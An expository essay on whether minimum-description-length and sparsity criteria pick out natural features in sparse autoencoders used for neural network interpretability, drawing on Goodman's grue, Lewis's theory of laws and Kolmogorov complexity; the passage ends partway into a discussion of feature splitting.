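# Does compression select natural features? Sparse dictionaries, description length and trivial solutions in neural network interpretability

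## Features, dictionaries and description length

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the internal values, and nobody writes down what those values stand for. Researchers often try to find out by breaking the network's internal state into "features", each of which stands for a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". They usually pick the set of features that gives the shortest or sparsest description of the internal state, but whether such a description is also meaningful is an open question.

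### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small one-layer language model, focusing on an activation with 512 numbers, one for each unit ("neuron") of the layer.

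Interpreting neurons one at a time, the obvious first approach, mostly fails. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and these neurons seem to be typical of language models. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 307,000 neurons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, its much larger successor GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

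### Superposition

One explanation is that the neuron is the wrong unit. A network might represent a feature as a direction in activation space that need not line up with any single neuron. The activation would then be the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's activations for pictures of an elephant and a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sums matched for activations but not for raw pixels.

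A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also produces a weak signal for several others, which is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when storing the extra features is worth this interference.

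A case with three features and two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Set the directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. A feature's readout is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, with negative values set to zero by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard component of neural networks. This is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with b set to zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and the readout is (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the readout is (½, ½, 0), so each appears at half its strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions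 sum to zero and the readout is (0, 0, 0).

So the arrangement works only when features seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, always at strength 1. The three-spoke arrangement then has an expected squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 perpendicular axes and always guess the average for feature 3, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the error is about 0.004 with superposition and 0.0475 with the alternative. At p = 0.5, superposition is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25.

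Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

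These are toy networks, and it is less clear what happens in large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and the methods for undoing it can return interpretable features even when it is absent.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of feature directions, the task is to recover those directions from the activations alone. A dictionary is a set of directions used to rebuild activations, and sparse dictionary learning is the search for a dictionary in which each activation needs only a few entries. Before the technique was used on language models, neuroscientists in the 1990s applied it to photographs of natural scenes and found that the resulting entries closely matched the responses of cells in the visual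 cortex. The most common version today is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer.

Its encoder turns an activation x into a list z of non-negative numbers, one for each unit of the hidden layer. These units are the latents. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Vz + b

Here E and V are matrices, a and b are constant offsets, and training sets all four. Column i of V is the direction that belongs to latent i, and the i-th entry of z is the strength of that latent. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a very large number of activations:

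loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active at once, low, but they cannot minimise it directly. Networks learn by gradient descent, which follows the effect of tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment to a strength almost never changes the number of non-zero entries. Researchers therefore minimise the sum of strengths, called the L1 penalty, instead. Barez and colleagues explain that an SAE could then halve the penalty without making the code any sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column of V. The reconstruction would stay the same. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every column at one.

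The L1 penalty also distorts the strengths. For a single latent whose correct strength is 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE therefore learns a strength of 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, remove this shrinkage with TopK, a rule by which the encoder keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

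Researchers are also free to choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations, with sizes ranging from 512 latents, the number of neurons in their layer, to 131,072. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4.

The three-spoke example shows why this freedom matters. Because w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to zero, every activation has infinitely many codes. The point (1, 0) is one unit of feature 1, but it is also one and a half units of feature 1 plus half a unit each of features 2 and 3. The L1 penalty is λ for the first code and 2.5λ for the second, so here the sparser code is also the correct one. But if we add a fourth latent along (½, √3/2), the activation that features 1 and 2 produce together, the code for that activation shrinks from two latents with a penalty of 2λ to one latent with a penalty of λ. The loss favors this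 latent even though it only represents a combination of existing features. In the limit, a dictionary with a latent for every activation would score perfectly without explaining anything.

The loss also doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with an activation. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because effects on the network's output can then serve as an independent check. For a related reason, they preferred a plain encoder to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, which run a separate search for every activation. Such an algorithm might find features that the network can't extract with its own, much simpler computations.

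### Description length

Sparsity is one measure of how brief a description is. A more general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to send something in a specified code.

Suppose someone wants to text a friend the day's bus departures, which run every 15 minutes from 06:00 to 23:45. The full list has 72 times of four digits each, or 288 digits. A much shorter message gives the rule "every 15 minutes from 0600 to 2345" and then the exceptions, such as two buses that leave four minutes late. "Every hour from 0600" is a slightly shorter rule, but it leaves 54 more buses to list. A rule that spells out every departure leaves no exceptions, but the message is no shorter than the full list. The best message minimizes the total length of the rule and its exceptions.

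Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the general recipe. Among the available hypotheses, choose the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number that describe the data D with the hypothesis's help. This two-part code is the simplest form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Grünwald's own example is curve fitting. A straight line through scattered points is cheap to state but leaves large errors to encode. With n points, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every one of them, but its coefficients cost a great deal and it predicts new points badly. The smallest total usually falls somewhere between, at a curve of modest degree with small errors.

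When a hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, there is only one reasonable choice for the second length, L(D | H) = −log P(D | H), which gives more probable data shorter codes. There is no such choice for L(H), and the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. The bus rule, for example, is short because English has a ready phrase for regular intervals. Grünwald warns that the procedure is then "in danger of becoming arbitrary". A theorem limits how much the choice of code matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data. But the constant may be large, so the theorem is of little help for small samples.

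A sparse dictionary is also a two-part description. The dictionary is the hypothesis, and the latents' strengths and the remaining error are the data given the hypothesis. The SAE loss only roughly approximates the total description length, because it leaves out the length of the dictionary.

### Scoring what a latent means

Training an SAE produces many unlabeled latents. A person can read the passages on which a latent is active and guess what they have in common, but not for millions of latents. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to SAE latents. A language model is given passages on which the latent is active and writes a short explanation. It then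 uses only that explanation to predict how active the latent will be on each token of some other passages. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Scores vary considerably even within one dictionary. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

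Predicting activity token by token takes a lot of computation, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests that need less. In detection, the language model only identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the latent.

A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate. Gao and colleagues recall a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scored well. Scores also depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random sample of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected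 the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For the token-by-token score on Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

Even a better test of this kind would relate a latent to the input text and leave out its effect on the network's output. A neuron may also stand for a single concept that humans have no word for, as OpenAI noted when it published the original method. Such a neuron would score badly despite representing only one concept.

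### Three meanings of "natural"

A natural feature has a non-arbitrary boundary, unlike a gerrymandered property such as "Korean on odd-numbered pages and French on even ones". A boundary can be non-arbitrary in at least three ways. A feature is natural in the data if it is one of the things that really vary from one text or image to the next, such as whether a picture contains an elephant. It is natural to humans if it matches a concept that people have or could readily grasp. It is natural for the network if the network's later computation depends on it.

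Many researchers hope that these coincide, though careful ones keep them apart. In their mathematical model, Klindt and colleagues distinguish the variables that generate the data from the network's activations, and they treat the claim that humans can interpret those variables as an optional assumption. Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining "feature". They were unhappy with "any function of the input", because "cat plus car" would then count. They also did not want to require that humans understand a feature, since AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They settled tentatively on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

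A small example from Bricken and colleagues shows how the meanings of "feature" can differ. A text has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, each equally often, and each is followed by a different token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so the network ends up using the feature "A or B". But the data vary along A, B, C and D separately, and if A is Korean text and B is an HTTP request, no human concept covers the pair. Reporting A and B as two features would therefore misdescribe the network, although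 it would be correct about the data.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) use the example of sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or hostile. A latent may predict sentiment, and adjusting it may change the tone of the output, while the network itself relies on something else to determine sentiment. Each of these claims needs its own test. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

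Neither the SAE loss nor L(H) + L(D | H) contains a term for any of the three kinds of naturalness. Does a short description still yield features that are natural in the data, natural to humans or used by the network? Or must researchers build in the naturalness beforehand by choosing which features and codes the search may consider?

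## The argument that compression alone can be satisfied trivially

An old argument in philosophy supports deciding which terms count as natural before measuring the length of a description. Every description uses some vocabulary, and with the right vocabulary any description is short. Suppose two friends text each other a bus timetable with 72 departures, which takes 288 digits. If they agree that the word "usual" stands for the full list, the message shrinks to one word, but neither friend has found a pattern in the timetable. If interpretability researchers can choose their vocabulary just as freely, a short description of a network is no better evidence that they have found a pattern in it.

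### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the argument in the 1950s. He asked why some generalizations gain support from their instances and others don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in this room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is, even though the two claims have the same form.

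In Goodman's main example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* describes, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. A thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two claims differ about any emerald not examined before t, which must be blue if it is grue.

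Rudolf Carnap objected that "grue" mentions a date, and that words fit for prediction should not refer to particular times or places. But whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone examines the thing before t, and green otherwise. For a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions a date: a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so no rule about grammar or definitions can pick out the better language. Goodman himself appealed to habit, since people have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue".

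Suppose the notebook covers 1,000 emeralds and uses one bit to record each as green or blue. A rule that gets them all right replaces those 1,000 bits with one short sentence. In English, the grue rule also has to include t, and picking one day out of a century takes about 15 bits. Minimum description length therefore favors green by about 15 bits in English and grue by the same margin in the other language. Adding more emeralds from before t doesn't change the margin, because both rules predict all of them correctly.

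### Lewis's one-line theory

David Lewis faced the same problem when defining laws of nature. On his account, the laws are the regularities in the system of truths about the world that best combines simplicity with strength, meaning the amount of information the system contains. Either is easy to achieve without the other. *Crash Course on Naturalness* (Sider, 2024) quotes a passage from an earlier book in which Lewis remarks that pure logic is simple but not strong, while an almanac is strong but not simple.

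*Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (Chen and Goldstein, 2021) illustrates the balance between brevity and informativeness with a world of charged particles and electromagnetic fields. One system lists the fields and charges at every point of spacetime, which is complete but enormously long. Another is the sentence "Things exist", which is short but almost empty. Maxwell's equations and the Lorentz force law take only a few lines and still convey a great deal about how the particles and fields behave, so they count as the laws.

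Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, then showed that any such system can be replaced by a trivially simple one. For any system S, however long, let F be a predicate that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in any other world, and treat F as a basic word. The sentence "everything is F", or ∀xFx in logical notation, is true in exactly the worlds where S is true, so it has all of S's content in one line. Strength no longer requires giving up any simplicity, so the best system may as well contain every truth there is. Every regularity would then be a law, including accidental ones such as the absence of gold spheres more than a mile across.

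To avoid this, Lewis requires the basic words of a system to refer only to perfectly natural properties (the usual examples are mass and charge). This rules out F, so the lengths of systems can be compared. He conceded that nobody had a good account of what makes one formulation simpler than another, but he thought the problem "downright insoluble" if all vocabularies were equally good. Chen and Goldstein mention a weaker version, from Hicks and Schaffer, in which naturalness is one more virtue to weigh against simplicity and strength.

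The restriction still leaves a role for compression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Properties*, Lewis also held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in perfectly natural terms. On that view, only the starting vocabulary needs a separate justification, and description length determines how natural every other property is. Sider has objected that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in the terms of basic physics, in which case they would rank as equally natural.

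### How much the choice of language can matter

Computer scientists have a standard answer to worries of this kind. It is the invariance theorem, the result mentioned earlier that limits how much the choice of programming language matters. Write K_A(s) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string s in language A, meaning the length of the shortest A program that prints s. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every s,

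|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c

Delahaye and Zenil (2008) give a short proof in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*. An interpreter for B written in A can run any B program, so putting it in front of the shortest B program for s produces an A program that prints s. K_A(s) is therefore at most K_B(s) plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The interpreters don't depend on s, so c doesn't either.

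Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the three people who proved the theorem independently, thought this was good enough for long texts. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts his conclusion that the complexity of *War and Peace* effectively has a unique value. But he was considering only "reasonable" languages, whose estimates he expected to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He needed the word "reasonable" for the same reason Lewis needs "natural". *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) also treats the constant between LISP and Python as irrelevant for long enough strings.

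The theorem gives a constant for each pair of languages but no single constant for all pairs, so Lewis's trick is still possible. Let D be a dataset of n bits that no Python program shorter than n bits can print. (Such datasets exist because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are strings of n bits.) Define a new language, Python-D, in which the one-bit program 1 prints D and every other program is a 0 followed by an ordinary Python program, which runs as usual. Python-D can do everything Python can with one extra bit, so it is a general-purpose language and the theorem applies to it. But D has a complexity of 1 in Python-D and at least n in Python, so the constant for this pair is at least n − 1. If the new language instead contained an equally incompressible string twice as long as D, the constant would be larger than the length of D.

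Delahaye and Zenil describe the same maneuver as burying the complexity of a string inside the machine that runs the program. They add that a suitable machine can reverse which of two strings is more complex. In *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, the constant is in effect the specification of one language in terms of the other. This is useful for thinking about Python-D, since nearly all of its specification is D.

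Languages that nobody designed to favor a particular answer might still rank strings similarly. Delahaye and Zenil tested this by running all 4,096 Turing machines of a very small size and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, and counting how often each type of system produced each short string. For strings of three bits, the two frequency rankings matched perfectly after they grouped strings that are reversals or complements of one another. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there are only three such groups, and two random rankings of three items match one time in six.

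### What a code chosen in advance can do

A counting argument is a better defense of compression. Suppose a researcher has to choose a code before seeing the data. No codeword can be the beginning of another, because the receiver has to know where each one stops, so the code has at most 2^m codewords of m bits or fewer. Of the 2^n possible datasets of n bits, at most 2^(n−k) can therefore have a codeword that saves k bits or more, which is a share of 2^(−k). Fewer than one dataset in a thousand can shrink by 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in a million by 20 or more.

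Python-D is subject to this limit like any other language. It makes the description of D much shorter and every other description one bit longer, so someone who chose it without knowing D would almost certainly have needed one more bit to describe their data. The cheating consists of choosing the language after seeing the data.

The same limit holds for data other than coin tosses. The length to beat is then −log₂ P(D) instead of n, where −log₂ P(D) is the length of D in the code that matches a probability distribution P. If the data come from P, the chance that a rival code chosen in advance saves k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). (Each dataset on which the rival code saves that much has a probability of at most 2^(−k) × 2^(−L(D)), where L(D) is its length in the rival code, and the terms 2^(−L(D)) add up to at most 1.) A saving of 20 bits is therefore good evidence that P is wrong and that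 the data have some structure that P leaves out.

Grünwald answers the charge that MDL is arbitrary by saying that "we are not allowed to use just any code we like". In refined MDL, a worst-case rule determines the code for each family of hypotheses, such as the polynomials of degree three. The researcher still has to choose the families, and Grünwald says that prior knowledge of the subject will often guide this choice.

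This counting argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't touch Goodman's problem.

A large saving is no accident, but that does not show that the words in the description are the right ones. The green rule and the grue rule each save nearly all of the gemologist's 1,000 bits, far more than luck could explain, yet the choice between them still depends on the last 15 bits.

### A dictionary chosen after the data

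A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not meet the condition that the code be fixed before the data is seen. Training fits the dictionary's directions to the same activations that the dictionary will describe, so its primitives are chosen after the data, as in Python-D. The sender and receiver can agree in advance only on a format, such as how many directions there are and how many bits each number takes, so the message must include the directions themselves. The SAE loss leaves out the length of this part, L(H), and without it the counting argument does not rule out trivial solutions.

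Researchers can also train the dictionary on some activations, freeze it, and measure how well it compresses held-out activations. For those, the dictionary is a code chosen in advance, so a latent that merely memorized one training activation will be useless. However, held-out activations from the same kind of text cannot reveal a grue-like latent whose two halves can be told apart only on another kind of text, just as examining more emeralds before t cannot distinguish "green" from "grue".

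The comparison between Lewis's F and a learned dictionary is this report's own, but philosophers have made related points about neural networks. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) uses grue to discuss images that fool classifiers. In one example, a network labels a picture of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues had found that networks trained only on such images still did well on new, ordinary ones. Buckner infers that the features behind these errors carry real information even though humans cannot recognize them. They might be genuine properties that only a machine can detect, or artifacts, like lens flare in a photograph. If they are genuine, a search limited to features that are natural to humans would miss some that the network uses.

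Others approach network features through Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". For Dennett, roughly, a pattern in some data is real if exploiting it allows a description of the data shorter than a plain listing. This is a test of compression, so it too needs some limit on vocabulary, or "everything is F" would pass. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar in minds and language models, and is cautious about how cleanly interpretability research will identify "which algorithms are the real ones". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) instead examines what it takes for a feature to represent something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites theories of natural kinds as grounds for expecting networks to converge on shared concepts, whereas *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation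 of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the possibility that human concepts are mere social conventions.

### Three trivial solutions and what removes them

Chen and Goldstein's rejected systems correspond to three ways in which a description of a network can score well and explain nothing.

| Trivial solution | As a theory of the world | As a description of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A list of the facts at every point | One latent for every activation |
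| Gerrymandered primitive | "Everything is F" | One symbol for a whole dataset, or one latent for an arbitrary mixture |
| Vacuous description | "Things exist" | "This part is a mathematical function" |

If the description length includes the dictionary, a lookup table no longer compresses the activations. Sending a million activations of 512 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, takes 4,096 bits per activation. A dictionary with a latent for every activation contains the same numbers, so sending it takes just as many bits. The sender must then use about 20 more bits per activation to identify the active latent, which makes the total about 20 million bits longer than with no dictionary.

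Counting the dictionary's length adds almost nothing to the total for a vacuous description, because its dictionary is nearly empty. Most of the length is in the other term, L(D | H). "This part is a mathematical function" is true of every layer of every network, so it rules out no activations and leaves all 4,096 bits of each one to send. A sparse autoencoder can also become vacuous if the researcher sets the sparsity penalty too high. In the earlier example of L1 shrinkage, the learned strength of 1 − λ/2 reaches zero at λ = 2. For λ ≥ 2, the latent is never active, so the code is perfectly sparse.

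Gerrymandered primitives are harder to rule out. Counting the length of definitions removes the extreme case, because defining F in a language chosen beforehand takes as long as stating S, so the one-line theory is no longer shorter. But a latent that mixes only a few features can still shorten the total description if those features occur together often enough. Suppose that describing a new direction takes 4,096 bits and recording each active latent takes 20. A single latent for two features that occur together saves 20 bits each time they do, so it shortens the total description after 205 occurrences, which is very few in a corpus of billions of tokens.

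The number of bits needed to describe a direction also doesn't depend on what the direction represents. At 8 bits per number, a direction of 512 numbers takes 4,096 bits whether it represents Korean text or a mixture of Korean text and HTTP requests. Counting these bits toward the description length limits how many directions a dictionary has, but any preference for natural ones has to come from the data.

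Sometimes the data do supply it, unlike in the emerald example. Carnap proposed a method for recovering qualities such as colors from facts about which experiences resemble each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Goodman illustrates it with six bars. The method uses only information about which bars have a color in common, and it forms the largest groups in which every bar resembles every other. In a favorable case, with some bars all black, some all green, some all red and some mixed, the groups are the bars containing black, the bars containing green and the bars containing red.

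Goodman pointed out that the method fails if green never occurs without black. Every green bar then resembles every black bar, and the green bars no longer form a group of their own. A sparse dictionary has the same problem. Let a be the direction for black and b the direction for green. With the dictionary {a, b}, a black bar needs one latent and a black-and-green bar needs two. With {a, a + b}, each needs only one. Both dictionaries have two directions and take the same number of bits to send, so the second gives the shorter description, even though it has no latent for green. More bars of the same kind would not change this, because green never appears alone in any of them.

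## What description length selects in sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and by L0, the average number of latents active at once. Neither measure accounts for dictionary size, so a wider dictionary nearly always looks better. One proposed remedy is to count bits instead of active latents. How well this works depends on whether the count includes the dictionary and how the code handles latents that tend to be active together.

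### Why sparsity alone favors wider dictionaries

As in the three-spoke example, adding a latent for a combination of features can lower L0 without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this step leads to the lookup table, which has one latent for every activation, an L0 of 1 and no error.

Reconstruction error doesn't provide a stopping point either. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained 288 dictionaries on activations from the image model DINOv3, and reconstruction improved whenever they widened the dictionary or allowed more of it to be active. Researchers also look for other signs that a dictionary is too wide. For the Qwen and Gemma dictionaries in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the criteria were reconstruction, agreement with the original model's predictions, and the share of latents that were rarely or never active. Counting rarely active latents discourages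 very wide dictionaries, but researchers still have to judge how many are too many.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed choosing SAEs by description length instead of L0, and called the result an MDL-SAE. In their two-part code, the sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, the strengths of the active latents. Among SAEs whose error is within a set limit, the best is the one with the shortest message.

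For a dictionary of D latents, the message for one activation takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which latent it belongs to. A lower L0 usually requires a wider dictionary for the same error, so the two factors pull in opposite directions. The pull against width is weak, though. Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent. With 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, doubling the width pays for itself if L0 falls from 65 to 62.

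Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think that a short message is enough. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of each latent could then depend on all the others. With 25,000 latents there are already more than 312 million pairs to consider. They therefore require independent additivity, which means that people can understand each latent alone and that the explanations simply add up:

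e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Here e(z) is the explanation of a whole set of active latents and e(zᵢ) is the explanation of a single latent. A linear decoder meets this requirement because each active latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction. So do trees of latents in which a child can be active only if its parent is, because people can understand each tree separately.

This is a restriction on the search, and Ayonrinde and colleagues justify it by the limits of human working memory. It makes explanations more natural to humans, but a network has no obvious reason to respect it. It also determines how to count the bits. If each latent has to make sense alone, its code should also stand alone, and the total length is the sum of the latents' separate lengths. For a latent that is simply on or off, and on with probability p, the shortest average length is the entropy

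H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A latent that is on half the time takes one bit per token to encode, and one that is on 10% of the time takes 0.469 bits.

### What the GPT-2 figures show

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with an openly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. It has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. With 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the code takes 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000), or 1,405 bits per token. The raw activation has 768 numbers, so sending it takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

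The SAE's code is almost four times shorter, but it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison slightly unfair. By standard information theory, a code that may lose 7% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, bits per number on average, which is 1,473 bits for all 768. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the order in which the sender lists the active latents carries no information. Leaving out the order saves log₂(65!), or 302 bits, and brings the SAE down to about 1,103. On these figures, the SAE's code is about a quarter shorter. The difference may be smaller still, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so they can be sent in fewer than 1,473 bits.

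The paper's third example is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying the sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. The paper's formula adds the 7 bits of a strength to this, which gives 2,006 bits per token. The paper reports 13,993 because the two numbers were multiplied instead, as one of the authors explains in the comments under the online version of *Interpretability as Compression*. The corrected figure is still above the SAE's 1,405 but now far below the 5,376 for raw activations.

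This dictionary is also larger than a trivial solution needs to be, because nearly all of its roughly 10⁶⁰² sequences never occur. A lookup table needs latents only for observed activations. For a billion observed tokens, it takes 30 bits to identify the right latent and 7 to encode its strength, for a total of 37 bits per token. By the formula, the lookup table's description is shorter than the SAE's by a factor of 38.

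The formula leaves out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the number of bits needed to send the decoder doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it becomes negligible in a large dataset. This is true of the SAE, whose 25,000 directions take 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a lookup table gains a new direction with every token, and each direction takes 5,376 bits.

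| Code for a GPT-2 activation | Bits per token, dictionary free | Bits per token, dictionary charged over a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent per observed token | 37 | 5,413 |

Here too, counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary excludes the lookup table. Testing on held-out text can also exclude it, but only if the researcher requires a close match. In a footnote to the online version, the authors concede that they can't always strictly rule out such solutions, because the result depends on the error tolerance and the dataset.

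### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the proposal on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained the SAEs on the images themselves and not on a network's activations. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the error, here a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and values of L0 that all meet it.
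3. Round the latents' strengths as coarsely as possible without noticeably increasing the error, which left about 5 bits per strength.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

Narrow dictionaries with many active latents produced small fragments of digits, and the description length rose in proportion to L0. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents produced nearly whole digits, but their descriptions were also long because identifying the active latents took more bits. Dictionaries between these extremes had the shortest descriptions, and their latents resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Earlier work on synthetic data, which treated features as the "simplest factorization" of activations, had found a similar minimum.

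The outcome is appealing, since people write digits in strokes. Strokes are natural to humans here and arguably natural in the data, but the experiment can't reveal anything about which features a network uses. The evidence for naturalness is also informal, since it comes from looking at a sample of latents from each dictionary.

Step 4 doesn't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary, so it doesn't penalize a dictionary of memorized digits for its size. A lookup table with one latent for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images would need about log₂ 60,000 + 5, or 21 bits per image. A dictionary of 1,000 strokes would need 30, even with only two active. If the lookup table had met the error limit, it would almost certainly have been selected. It presumably didn't because new digits differ too much from the stored ones. The result therefore depended on the requirement in step 1 that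 the SAE work on test images, and a looser tolerance could have changed which dictionary was selected.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

As dictionaries grow, SAEs often replace one feature with several narrower latents, which is known as feature splitting. This is sometimes useful, as when a latent for mathematical terminology splits into separate latents for quantifiers and category theory, but not always. One dictionary contained dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

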